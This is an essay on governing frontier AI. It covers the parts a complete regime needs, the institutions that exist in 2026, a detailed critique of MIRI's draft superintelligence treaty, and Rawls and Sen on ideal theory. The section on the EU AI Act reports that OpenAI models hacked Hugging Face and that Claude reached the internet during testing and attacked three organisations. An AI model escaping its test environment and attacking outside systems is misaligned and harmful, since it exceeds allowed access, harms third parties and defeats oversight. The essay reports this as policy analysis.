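# Do complete plans for governing advanced AI help when the institutions they need do not exist?

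## What a complete target regime is, and which institutions are missing

AI governance is the making and study of the laws, norms, bodies and procedures that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, describes the field's purpose as helping the world choose what part advanced AI will play in its future and get through the transition. Much of the field concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that was in this category in 2024 has probably dropped out by 2026, so rules for frontier AI have to be written for models that nobody has seen yet.

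A regime is the rules, bodies and procedures by which people govern a subject, within a state or between states. Civil aviation has a mature one. Governments agree on common standards through a United Nations agency, national authorities certify aircraft and pilots, investigators examine crashes, and an airline that breaks the rules can lose its right to fly. Frontier AI has scattered pieces of a regime and a large literature on the missing ones. Most proposals deal with a single piece. The review sorts them into types such as pauses in development, licences, safety practices inside laboratories, controls on inputs, new national bodies, and new international agreements and institutions. According to the review, the field has done more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

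Some writers have proposed a complete target regime, which is a plan that sets out every working part of a regime for governing advanced AI and presents it as the goal. Such plans usually depend on institutions that no one has created. An official, legislator or company employee who has to act this year may reasonably ask whether describing those institutions in detail helps or misleads people.

### The working parts

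A plan for frontier AI is complete when it covers five matters:

- Scope: which models, chips, companies and activities the rules cover. A rule might apply only to models on sale, or also to models that a company trains and tests in private.
- Authority: who makes the rules and grants permissions, and what gives them the right to do so (a statute, a treaty, a contract).
- Verification: how anyone would find out that a developer or a state had broken the rules, whether through inspections, tests of models, records of chip sales or reports from insiders.
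- Enforcement: what happens to a violator, and who makes it happen.
- Decision rules: who settles the hard cases, by what vote and how quickly, and how members change the rules when the technology changes.

These parts depend on one another. Inspectors cannot start work until someone has set the scope, and a penalty requires a finding by someone with the authority to make it. Designing everything at once is attractive mainly because it exposes gaps in the plan. For example, a proposal for licences can look finished even if it doesn't specify who would detect a company training a model without one.

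Several kinds of document are easily confused with a complete target regime. A list of principles states what its signatories value, such as human control over AI, but not who must do what. A roadmap gives steps in order but may leave the end goal vague. A company safety policy can be quite detailed, but one firm writes it, interprets it and can rewrite it. A forecast describes what will probably happen, so events can prove it wrong. A target regime can be unlikely and still be a good target, though its low chance of adoption surely matters when people decide how hard to push for it. Real documents mix these types. For instance, a draft international agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) might set out a target in treaty form and justify it with a forecast of what happens without a treaty.

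### Benchmark, target and gauge

Philosophers have debated a similar question about justice. Ideal theory tries to describe a perfect version of something, usually a just society. Non-ideal theory concerns what is better or worse, what to aim at, and how to act when the world falls short of the ideal. John Rawls is the best-known modern defender of ideal theory. One of its critics, the economist Amartya Sen, argued that people should compare the options they could actually bring about. The debate is easier to follow if we separate three purposes an ideal might serve.

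An ideal can serve as a benchmark for ranking options. Suppose the ideal for frontier AI includes an independent body that tests every model before release. A law that lets a public authority examine a model then ranks above a pledge by each company to hire its own auditor. People can use the ideal this way without believing that the body will ever exist. But the ranking assumes that options closer to the ideal are better, which is sometimes false.

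An ideal can also serve as a target, a long-term goal. A government that wanted an international inspectorate for frontier AI in twenty years might value a modest exchange of testing methods with a rival power today, because officials who have compared methods could later agree on what inspectors should look for. Feasibility matters a great deal for a target. If the great powers would never admit inspectors, advocates of the inspectorate may work toward it for years and miss agreements they could have reached.

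A complete plan's remaining job is to guide what people may or must do now. If a company is about to train a model that the complete regime would forbid without a licence, but no office issues licences, the company might conclude that it must not train the model at all. It might instead conclude that a rule meant to bind everyone does not bind it while its competitors carry on. The plan does not settle which conclusion is right, because the rule was written for a world in which the licensing office exists and competitors must apply too.

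A plan may serve one purpose well and another badly. The licensing regime in these examples is a decent benchmark, an uncertain target and a poor gauge. A far less ambitious rule, such as one that a developer should warn other governments within a day of a serious accident, could guide conduct immediately but would be of little use for ranking whole systems of law. Arguments about complete plans often go wrong because they confuse these purposes. A critic may correctly show that a plan is a bad guide for next year, while a defender correctly replies that it describes a better world than ours.

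These plans are "ideal" in a different sense from Rawls's. He worked out his principles by assuming full compliance, meaning that everyone accepts the rules and obeys them. Someone who designs an AI regime with inspectors and penalties expects cheating, but assumes that the inspectorate exists and has money and competent staff, and that the states that matter have joined.

### The 2018 agenda

The idea entered AI governance as a research programme in 2018. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an agenda from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, divided the field into three clusters. The "technical landscape" cluster covered questions about what AI could do, how soon and how safely. The "AI politics" cluster covered how firms, governments and publics would compete and cooperate. The "AI ideal governance" cluster started from the question "if we could sufficiently cooperate, what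 might we cooperate to build?"

Dafoe asked for three kinds of work there. The first was to find values around which different groups could coordinate, and ways to mediate where values conflict; he saw a basic tension between security and autonomy. The second was to design institutions that could keep new extreme risks in check. He thought this might require central control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects with the ability to shut them down, so he asked which arrangement would do the job while infringing least. The institutions also had to withstand totalitarian capture and the tyranny of the majority, and he advised recruiting political scientists to work on this problem before trying to reinvent good government. The third was to produce a simple and broadly appealing account of what everyone would gain by cooperating.

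He started from the ideal mostly because it could serve as a target. People who know what they want can steer events toward it, and rivals can coordinate on a vision that appeals to them all. But he also thought the findings would bear on decisions in 2018. In his view, governing an AI company and governing a future coalition of states raise overlapping problems, which differ mainly in whose interests need a voice, in the need to compete militarily and economically, and in the stakes. It would therefore make sense to build the right principles into institutions early, while the stakes were low. His example was a collective commitment to redistribute wealth, which people may accept more readily before they know who will be rich.

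Dafoe wanted proposals that powerful actors would have an incentive to accept and that would remain politically stable. If researchers could find such a model, he wrote, the problem "reduces to one of sequencing", of getting from the present to that model. But sequencing is still a large problem. It includes every decision that people must take while the institutions are missing, and a step that makes sense once the regime is complete may be useless or harmful before then. Dafoe did not claim to have solved this, and he called the cluster the least developed part of his agenda.

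His most concrete sketch of institutions appears under AI politics, where he considered how states might avoid or end an arms race. He described four models of rising strength:

- an international safety agency that sets standards, so that everyone knows what counts as compliance;
- a body like the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would also verify compliance, rule on breaches and authorise states to impose sanctions;
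- an institution strong enough to enforce cooperation itself;
- an "Atomic Development Authority", named after an early plan for nuclear energy, which would control the dangerous technology directly and hold a monopoly on it.

Dafoe judged the standard-setting agency feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. He mainly had questions about the stronger models, beginning with whether great powers would ever give up enough power to a global inspector. He also observed that international cooperation often begins with norms, moves on to weak treaties between a few states, and only then produces institutions. That sequence is a convenient scale for judging how far cooperation on AI has progressed.

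### What exists in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission enforcement powers written specifically for general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. In one market, then, a public body has authority over these models, a means of verification and a penalty.

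The Act was soon tested. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the matter in October, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) described it as an investigation by the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act. The procedure had not reached that stage. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, from early December, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only requests for information, to which both companies had replied. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

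The Act's weak point is its scope, because it has exemptions for research and the break-ins began in test environments. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Constantin reported that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, nobody can be sure that the EU's powers cover what a developer does inside its own laboratory.

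The United States has taken another route, a voluntary accord with industry that the White House presented together with an executive order on 29 September 2026. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Deadlines followed on 3 December, when officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January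 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance by the January date.

These commitments have deadlines, which most statements of principle lack, but the accord is weak when measured against the five working parts. Each company pays its auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews compliance. A signatory that missed every deadline would be embarrassed and might displease the president, but it would face no penalty under the accord.

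The United States and China now have a channel for discussing AI. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also confirmed a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

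The Shenzhen meeting added a norm. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent reported an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, Xi took the broader position that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. This is the beginning of Dafoe's scale, since it consists of a rough mutual understanding and a telephone line.

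Several governments also run AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Britain opened its institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025; the American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. The institutes have much of the skill that verification would need but almost none of the authority. Developers have given them access to models before release by agreement, and the British institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release.

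### The parts with no body behind them

The largest gap inside the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, is a licensing authority. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law and AI, reviews the powers the government already has and concludes that a comprehensive regime would probably need substantial new legislation. It defines full oversight as the ability to track and license the hardware for frontier AI, to track and license the creation of frontier systems, and to license their dissemination. It adds that, in any case, a president should not normally create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress.

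Parts of a licensing regime already exist in American law. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence, includes a power to collect information. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on the act to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. The act also lets the president allocate scarce materials. In theory the government could use this power to ration advanced chips to companies that met licensing conditions, but no administration has used it since the end of the Cold War, and the memorandum describes this use as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Export controls are closer to a working licence. American officials already decide which advanced chips may go to China, but the rules generally do not cover openly published software, so they can do little about an open model once it is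 released.

The memorandum was written some time after January 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Defense Production Act, which Congress had last renewed in 2019, was due to expire in September 2025. The memorandum's details are therefore out of date, and the reporting duty, the most advanced of the fragments, no longer exists. The main finding has held up better because it depends on the absence of a licensing statute, which the administration's measures of autumn 2026 do not supply. Controls on hardware exports have grown. In November, AsiaOne noted, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres that rent out computing power. A licensing office of a sort therefore exists, but it decides who may have chips, not whether a model is safe to train.

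The Defense Production Act allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the president's approval and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for carrying them out. The memorandum suggests that laboratories could use this to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree on a pause or a set pace for larger training runs, and calls the possible result a voluntary pseudo-licensing regime. By contrast, the accord's published headings (controls, audits, boards) all concern what each company does internally, and none covers a joint limit on training.

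Even fewer of these institutions exist internationally. Eight years after Dafoe called a standard-setting agency feasible, no international body can set binding safety standards for frontier AI models, so the weakest of his four institutional models is missing along with the three stronger ones. No one carries out inspections on behalf of several states. An alert channel between Washington and Beijing works only if the government that has had an accident decides to report it, and exchanging testing practices does not show either side what the other is training.

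Enforcement is limited in a similar way. The Commission can fine a company or keep its model out of the European market, which are serious threats to a firm that sells in Europe but not to a developer with no European business, or to a state that builds frontier models for its own army. Bloomberg also reports that proceedings against two American companies could raise tensions with an administration that has accused the EU of targeting US firms, so even the strongest existing enforcer has to consider how a foreign government might react.

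Decision rules are the least developed part of the regime, and the part drafters are most likely to leave until last. A complete regime needs someone who can rule that a particular model is too dangerous to finish training, or that a paused project may restart. In December 2026, company managers make that choice nearly everywhere, though the European Commission can intervene in the European market and national governments can improvise under emergency laws. If American and Chinese officials disagreed about whether an accident was serious enough to report, no third party would have the authority to decide.

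## One proposed treaty, part by part

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty that covers all five working parts of a regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with a commentary on each and a list of older treaties with similar provisions. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

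Treaty drafts this detailed are recent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was one of only a few attempts at the time to put global limits into treaty language. By 2025 there were enough proposals for a review, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), to compare them. MIRI's text grew out of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two of the institute's researchers. Its drafters described themselves as "not well-versed in international law". That draft gave verification to a strong central authority, whereas the November text leaves most of it to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues also prepared a shorter version for a 2026 conference. It uses the same thresholds, as does MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

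### Who joins

The agreement starts with the United States and China because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The halt therefore has to cover every country eventually.

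The drafters expect nearly all states to join, partly under pressure from the two leading states and partly for access to hardware. Members could own AI chips under supervision but would need special permission to sell them to outsiders. Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a state. The drafters point to nuclear inspections as a model. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

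### Limits on training

The agreement measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs while it adjusts a model. It has three limits:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
- Anyone who wants to train with more than 10^22 FLOP must report the run beforehand and get approval.

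The ban's threshold is below the computing used to train some models that already existed in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. They would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing goes into it, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low threshold to leave a margin for error, and cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which navies scrapped warships they had already built. The separate limit on further training deals with models whose files are public. Governments cannot recall those files, but they can try to stop anyone from improving the models substantially.

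A developer in the monitored band must hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data and estimate the computing power it will use. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, which the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), an international staff, maintains. The CTB can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt projects such as medical software or self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objects.

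### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors can't see a training run from outside, so the treaty regulates the hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, counts as a covered cluster and must sit in a facility declared to the CTB. States have 120 days from the agreement's start to find, list and consolidate these clusters, and must update the list at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The owners keep their property, and large data centres can stay where they are.

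Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that 100,000 chips in one place are easy to spot from the building and its power supply, and that intelligence services can probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Governments would have to work from sales records, compulsory reports, interviews with technicians and informants.

New chips are easier to follow because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines the process requires. Under Article VI, the CTB would track each chip from the factory to its data centre. Any factory it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

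Article VII covers what happens inside the data centres. Inference, or running a finished model, would remain legal, so inspectors would have to be able to tell it from training. They could watch power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training needs far more traffic between them. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

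### Research

Limits on computing would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Article VIII therefore restricts work on better general-purpose training methods, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The CTB would sort this research into a controlled category, which governments monitor, and a prohibited one. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

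Each state would need a domestic agency to tell researchers which work is restricted and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But they also count about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and around a million who work for the main hardware companies.

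They say such restrictions are normally a bad idea and defend these only as necessary. The American legal basis is uncertain. Their closest precedent is the rule that certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb could have led the Supreme Court to rule on whether that violates free speech, but the government dropped the case.

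### Who decides, and what happens to violators

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. It appoints the CTB's Director-General, sets the budget and approves inspections, and either country can veto the CTB's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the agreement. Other countries in the agreement can suggest amendments but cannot vote on them.

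A state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If that fails, it can ask the council to order a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the order, and no state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. When the council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, require a state to give up hardware or call for sanctions.

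Article XII contains the treaty's strongest measures. A member with credible evidence that anyone, including a state outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facility. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and stop once the threat has gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would act this way anyway, and that written conditions make deterrence clearer and abuse harder.

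A state may leave after giving 12 months' notice. By then it must have surrendered its covered chips and advanced chipmaking equipment to custodians approved by the council, or put them permanently out of use. The drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they found in older treaties. They cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons under sanctions.

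### What the parts need

The table lists the institution or capacity that each part of the agreement needs. The times in the last column come from Scher and colleagues. Their figures for monitoring built into chips draw on *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.

| Part | What it needs | In place in December 2026? | Time to build |
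|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions (Articles III, XIV) | An Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body | No | No estimate |
| Training limits (IV) | American and Chinese inspectors at training sites, and a list of approved techniques | No | No estimate |
| Chip registration (V) | A complete list of clusters above 16 H100s | No, though intelligence services probably know the largest sites | 120 days in Article V, two years in an appendix |
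| Chip production (VI) | Tracking from factory to data centre | In fragments, through export controls | No estimate |
| Chip use (VII) | Inspectors on site, and later tamper-resistant monitoring in the chips | No | For the chips, two to five years of development, then one to two years to retrofit old ones or about four to produce new ones |
| Research limits (VIII, IX) | An agency in each state, with new penalties in law | No | No estimate |
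| Inspections (X) | An agreed pool of inspectors, protected channels for informants, and national intelligence | Only the intelligence services and some whistleblower laws | No estimate |
| Breaches (XI, XII) | A body to rule on violations, and the means of coercion | Only the means of coercion | No estimate for the body |
| Withdrawal (XV) | Custodians for a departing state's hardware | No | No estimate, but 12 months' notice |

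Most of the last column is empty, including the row for the CTB, which nearly every other part depends on. The rows that list something already in place mostly concern spying, export controls and force. The great powers could use these now, without the inspectors and rulings that are supposed to establish when force is justified.

If engineers need two to five years to develop the chip monitoring and another one or two to retrofit old chips, the whole job takes three to seven years. Until then, the agreement relies on people in data centres. Scher and colleagues say that less secure monitoring could be ready within months, but chip owners with a government's resources could probably defeat it. When Scher and colleagues wrote, they knew of no significant progress on the secure version.

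### Gaps that appear when the parts are joined

A proposal that only caps training can leave open how many chips a person may own without reporting them. A full draft has to set a number consistent with the cap. Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s partly because a cluster of that size, running at a realistic speed, would need about a week to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the banned one. They also wanted to leave hobbyists alone and doubted that inspectors could find much smaller clusters.

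The schedule for finding chips follows from the same arithmetic. A cluster of 1,000 H100s takes about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and the appendix gives governments until Day 10 to find clusters of that size. A cluster of 100 takes 117 days and has a deadline of Day 100. The smallest covered clusters take two years and have a deadline of Year 2. Under this plan, governments would find each cluster by about the time it could first be used to break the ban. This is good design, and a reader can check it only because the threshold, the assumed speed and the deadlines are all in one document.

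The same check shows that the deadlines suit the limit on new models but are too long for the limit on further training of existing models, which is ten times lower. At the drafters' assumed speed, 100 H100s would reach that lower limit in about 12 days and 16 would reach it in 73. Someone with a small hidden cluster could keep training a powerful public model well past the legal limit long before the authorities were due to find the chips. This is also the easiest violation to attempt, since it needs no new model. Scher and colleagues could shorten the deadlines, but they say that small clusters are the hardest to find.

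The treaty's text also conflicts with its appendix. Article V obliges every state to locate and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days, while the appendix allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100s. A government that took the full two years would be in breach of Article V from the fifth month. The commentary on Article V discusses a staged version of the rule, but the article keeps the single deadline. In a real treaty, a mistake like this would give a rival an early excuse to accuse that government of cheating.

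The treaty's chip rules depend on its research ban working almost at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If that continued for a year after the agreement began, 16 chips could match a present-day 10^24 run in about eight months, before the search for small clusters was due to end. But the research ban is among the slowest parts of the plan to build, because it depends on new agencies and penal laws in every member state, and Article IX sets no deadline for either. In the United States, the ban would also have to survive a free-speech challenge.

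Inspections have a similar problem. The council approves a challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote to stop it. Either country could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement or used force improperly under Article XII. This leaves the two states that matter most with few options between a blocked inspection and unilateral action.

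This may be deliberate. Neither government is likely to sign an agreement that lets the other send inspectors into its laboratories at will, and the drafters wanted each to give up as little autonomy as possible. They rely on each side's own intelligence services, to which the CTB must pass everything it learns. Each side could also learn something from the other's refusal. Still, most readers of a summary that mentioned "challenge inspections" would expect more than Articles III and X together provide.

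Smaller states have the most to worry about, because they would have no vote when the council amended the agreement and would lose all their serious AI hardware if they left. Someone in Delhi or Paris could reasonably conclude from Articles III, XIV and XV that joining means accepting whatever Washington and Beijing agree on later. Scher and colleagues expect countries with large economies or armed forces to join only if it suits their interests, and leave seats on the council open to negotiation. Wide membership may well depend on negotiating over those seats.

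Finally, several deadlines run from the day the agreement enters into force, but none of the fifteen articles specifies how that happens or how many ratifications it takes. Inspectors are supposed to be deploying to every cluster above 10,000 H100s on that same day, and no monitored training run could begin until the CTB had published its list of approved techniques. The CTB would therefore need money, staff and rules before the agreement that creates it took effect. The appendix asks governments to start tracking chips and to start training personnel beforehand, but it does not cover an interim CTB.

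Most of these faults look repairable, and a team of treaty lawyers would probably catch them. A large part of a complete text's value is that critics can say exactly what is wrong with it. But this check covers only whether the parts fit together, and a treaty could pass it even if no government would sign it.

### Guesses and political will

The treaty language makes the proposal look more settled than it is. Scher and colleagues say that many of their quantities "should still be treated only as guesses", and that they kept the numbers in the articles to make the proposal more concrete. Seven bracketed notes leave essential details to annexes that nobody has written, including a precise definition of an AI chip and the methods for monitoring training runs and factories.

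Some of the supporting figures are also rough. The estimate of 5,000 researchers comes from adding up the contributors credited on six companies' models, 2,708 in all, and then allowing for companies that publish no such lists. The estimate of H100s smuggled into China ranges from 100,000 to one million. Even the low figure would be enough for ten clusters of 10,000 chips, each of which could reach the ban's threshold in little more than a day. An American negotiator would want that range narrowed before trusting any Chinese declaration.

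Other judgements in the treaty depend on when they were made. Inspectors can check whether someone is training a new model far more easily than they can check what an existing model is doing. Scher and colleagues accepted this weakness because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much in August 2025. Models have improved considerably since then, and the more research they can do, the less it helps to know that a data centre is only running existing models. The drafters warn that monitoring gets harder with each delay and could become impossible, and they claim the agreement would be technically sufficient only "if implemented today".

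They write that the political will for a halt does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to one. They also list the agreement's drawbacks. It gives up useful AI, risks leaking secrets through verification, creates some openings for authoritarian abuse and gives up America's technological lead. Giving up the lead would be hard to defend in Washington, where officials have spent years restricting chip exports to protect it.

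MIRI's case for publishing anyway is that leaders might change their minds quickly and would then need something to negotiate from. Policies often lack political support until they suddenly gain it, it argues, and possible triggers include a near miss, public pressure or better-informed officials. MIRI does not expect governments to jump straight to the agreement. It sketches a sequence in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then open secure channels and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The alert channel between Washington and Beijing belongs near the start of this sequence. Scher and colleagues call their longer version a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

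The argument depends on Scher and colleagues' belief that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough. Many experts put the danger lower or expect careful development to reduce it. A leader who fully accepted the danger could still refuse to sign for fear that the other side would cheat in the years before reliable verification existed. Learning more about the danger would not remove that fear, but better verification might, and governments could fund research on verification now.

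### Two plans with different ends

ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. In the plan's first phase, countries would immediately create laws and institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second phase adds international institutions to keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states or development by rogue groups. The final phase aims for powerful AI that people can control. ControlAI's plan begins with national law, whereas MIRI's halt has no fixed length and depends from the start on a deal between two powers. In a separate brief for governments, ControlAI proposes turning the AI safety institutes into regulators that license frontier developers, meaning companies whose models pass set levels of computing and of general ability.

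In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more modest plan that would let development continue under minimum standards. An international organisation would certify jurisdictions rather than companies by checking whether each country's regulator met the standard, much as international bodies audit national aviation authorities. Participating states would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not stop an army from building a dangerous model.

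All three plans need a public authority in each major country with legal power over its developers, an international body that checks on states, and some way to deal with states that refuse to take part. None of these exists in full, though the European Commission comes closest to the national authority. The plans differ over what the authority should forbid. The MIRI draft would have it stop frontier training altogether, ControlAI's plan would have it license developers but ban superintelligence, and Trager's would have it let developers continue if they met the standard. A government that has not chosen between these aims would need the authority under any of them, but it has much less reason to start moving every cluster of 17 chips into a declared building.

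## Rawls's ideal theory and Sen's case against it

MIRI, ControlAI and Trager's group each give a government a standard for judging its own laws, and the three standards conflict. Before choosing one, a government might ask whether it needs to know what the perfect regime would be to tell better arrangements from worse ones. Philosophers have argued about the same question about justice since the 2000s, and most of them start from John Rawls.

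### Rawls's account

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles would govern a perfectly just society. To find them, he imagined people choosing rules for their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, talented or not. He called this the original position, and argued that people in it would choose two principles. One gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as free speech and the vote. The other allows inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities do the most good for the worst-off. The liberties come first, so a society may not trade them for higher incomes.

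Rawls worked out these principles for a society with some convenient features:

- It is well ordered, meaning that people know and accept the same principles of justice and their main institutions follow them.
- It has full compliance, so (nearly) everyone obeys.
- It enjoys favourable conditions, without poverty, technical backwardness or cultural hardship severe enough to put just institutions out of reach.
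- Its members are recognisably human. They respond to material incentives, for instance, and Rawls ruled out principles that such people could not keep up over time.

He also left out relations with other countries, to keep the problem manageable.

Rawls knew that no existing society looks like this, but he thought people have to settle what an ideal society would be before they can deal properly with injustice. He wrote that ideal theory provides "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems". He expected the ideal to serve as a benchmark, a target and a gauge. He used it as a benchmark by judging existing institutions unjust to the extent that they depart from it without good reason.

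### What Sen objected to

Amartya Sen admired Rawls but thought he had started in the wrong place. He set out his case in a 2006 article, *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?*, and at length in a book, *The Idea of Justice* (2009). The article calls Rawls's approach "transcendental", and the book expands the label to transcendental institutionalism. Sen defines it by two features:

- It tries to identify perfect justice, instead of comparing states of affairs that people could actually bring about.
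- It concentrates on getting the institutions right, and pays much less attention to how people would behave under them and how their lives would go.

*Senses of Sen*, a review in which five law professors discuss the book (Arjona, Jamal and colleagues, 2012), explains the second feature with two Sanskrit words that Sen borrowed. *Niti* means proper organisation and correct conduct, while *nyaya* means justice as it turns out in the world. Sen wanted people to look for institutions that promote justice, and warned against treating the institutions themselves as justice. A government could make the same mistake with AI by founding a safety institute with an excellent charter and treating the charter as safety, even though the institute had no right to see the models.

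Sen objects to the search for a perfectly just society because it doesn't help us compare imperfect ones. In *The Idea of Justice*, a lecture he gave while finishing the book of the same name, Sen (2008) compared the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country after it had insured them all and fixed nothing else. Neither country is perfectly just, so a theory that only sorts societies into "just" and "not just" treats them alike, though almost anyone can see that the second is better. Sen adds that such a theory would have been little help to Adam Smith or Mary Wollstonecraft, who wanted to abolish slavery in a world that would have stayed unjust in many other ways.

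### The argument from disagreement

Sen gives two main arguments against beginning with the ideal. One uses a story about three children and a flute. Anne claims the flute because she is the only one who can play it. Bob claims it because he is poor and has no other toys. Carla claims it because she spent months making it. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, will lean towards Anne. An egalitarian will pick Bob, and a libertarian will insist that the flute is Carla's. Nobody in this dispute is being selfish or has failed to think. The argument runs:

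1. A transcendental theory has to identify one arrangement, or one set of principles, as perfectly just.
2. People who reason carefully and impartially can still end up with rival principles.
3. Rival principles can pick out different arrangements as perfect.
4. So there may be no single ideal that all reasonable people would accept, and anyone who waits for one before acting may wait for ever.

Sen argues that people with rival principles often still agree about particular comparisons. All three philosophers would object if a passer-by took the flute for firewood. Arjona and colleagues quote Sen's phrase for this, a "plurality of sustainable reasons". People can be sure that a famine is unjust, and act to stop it, without agreeing on which reason matters most.

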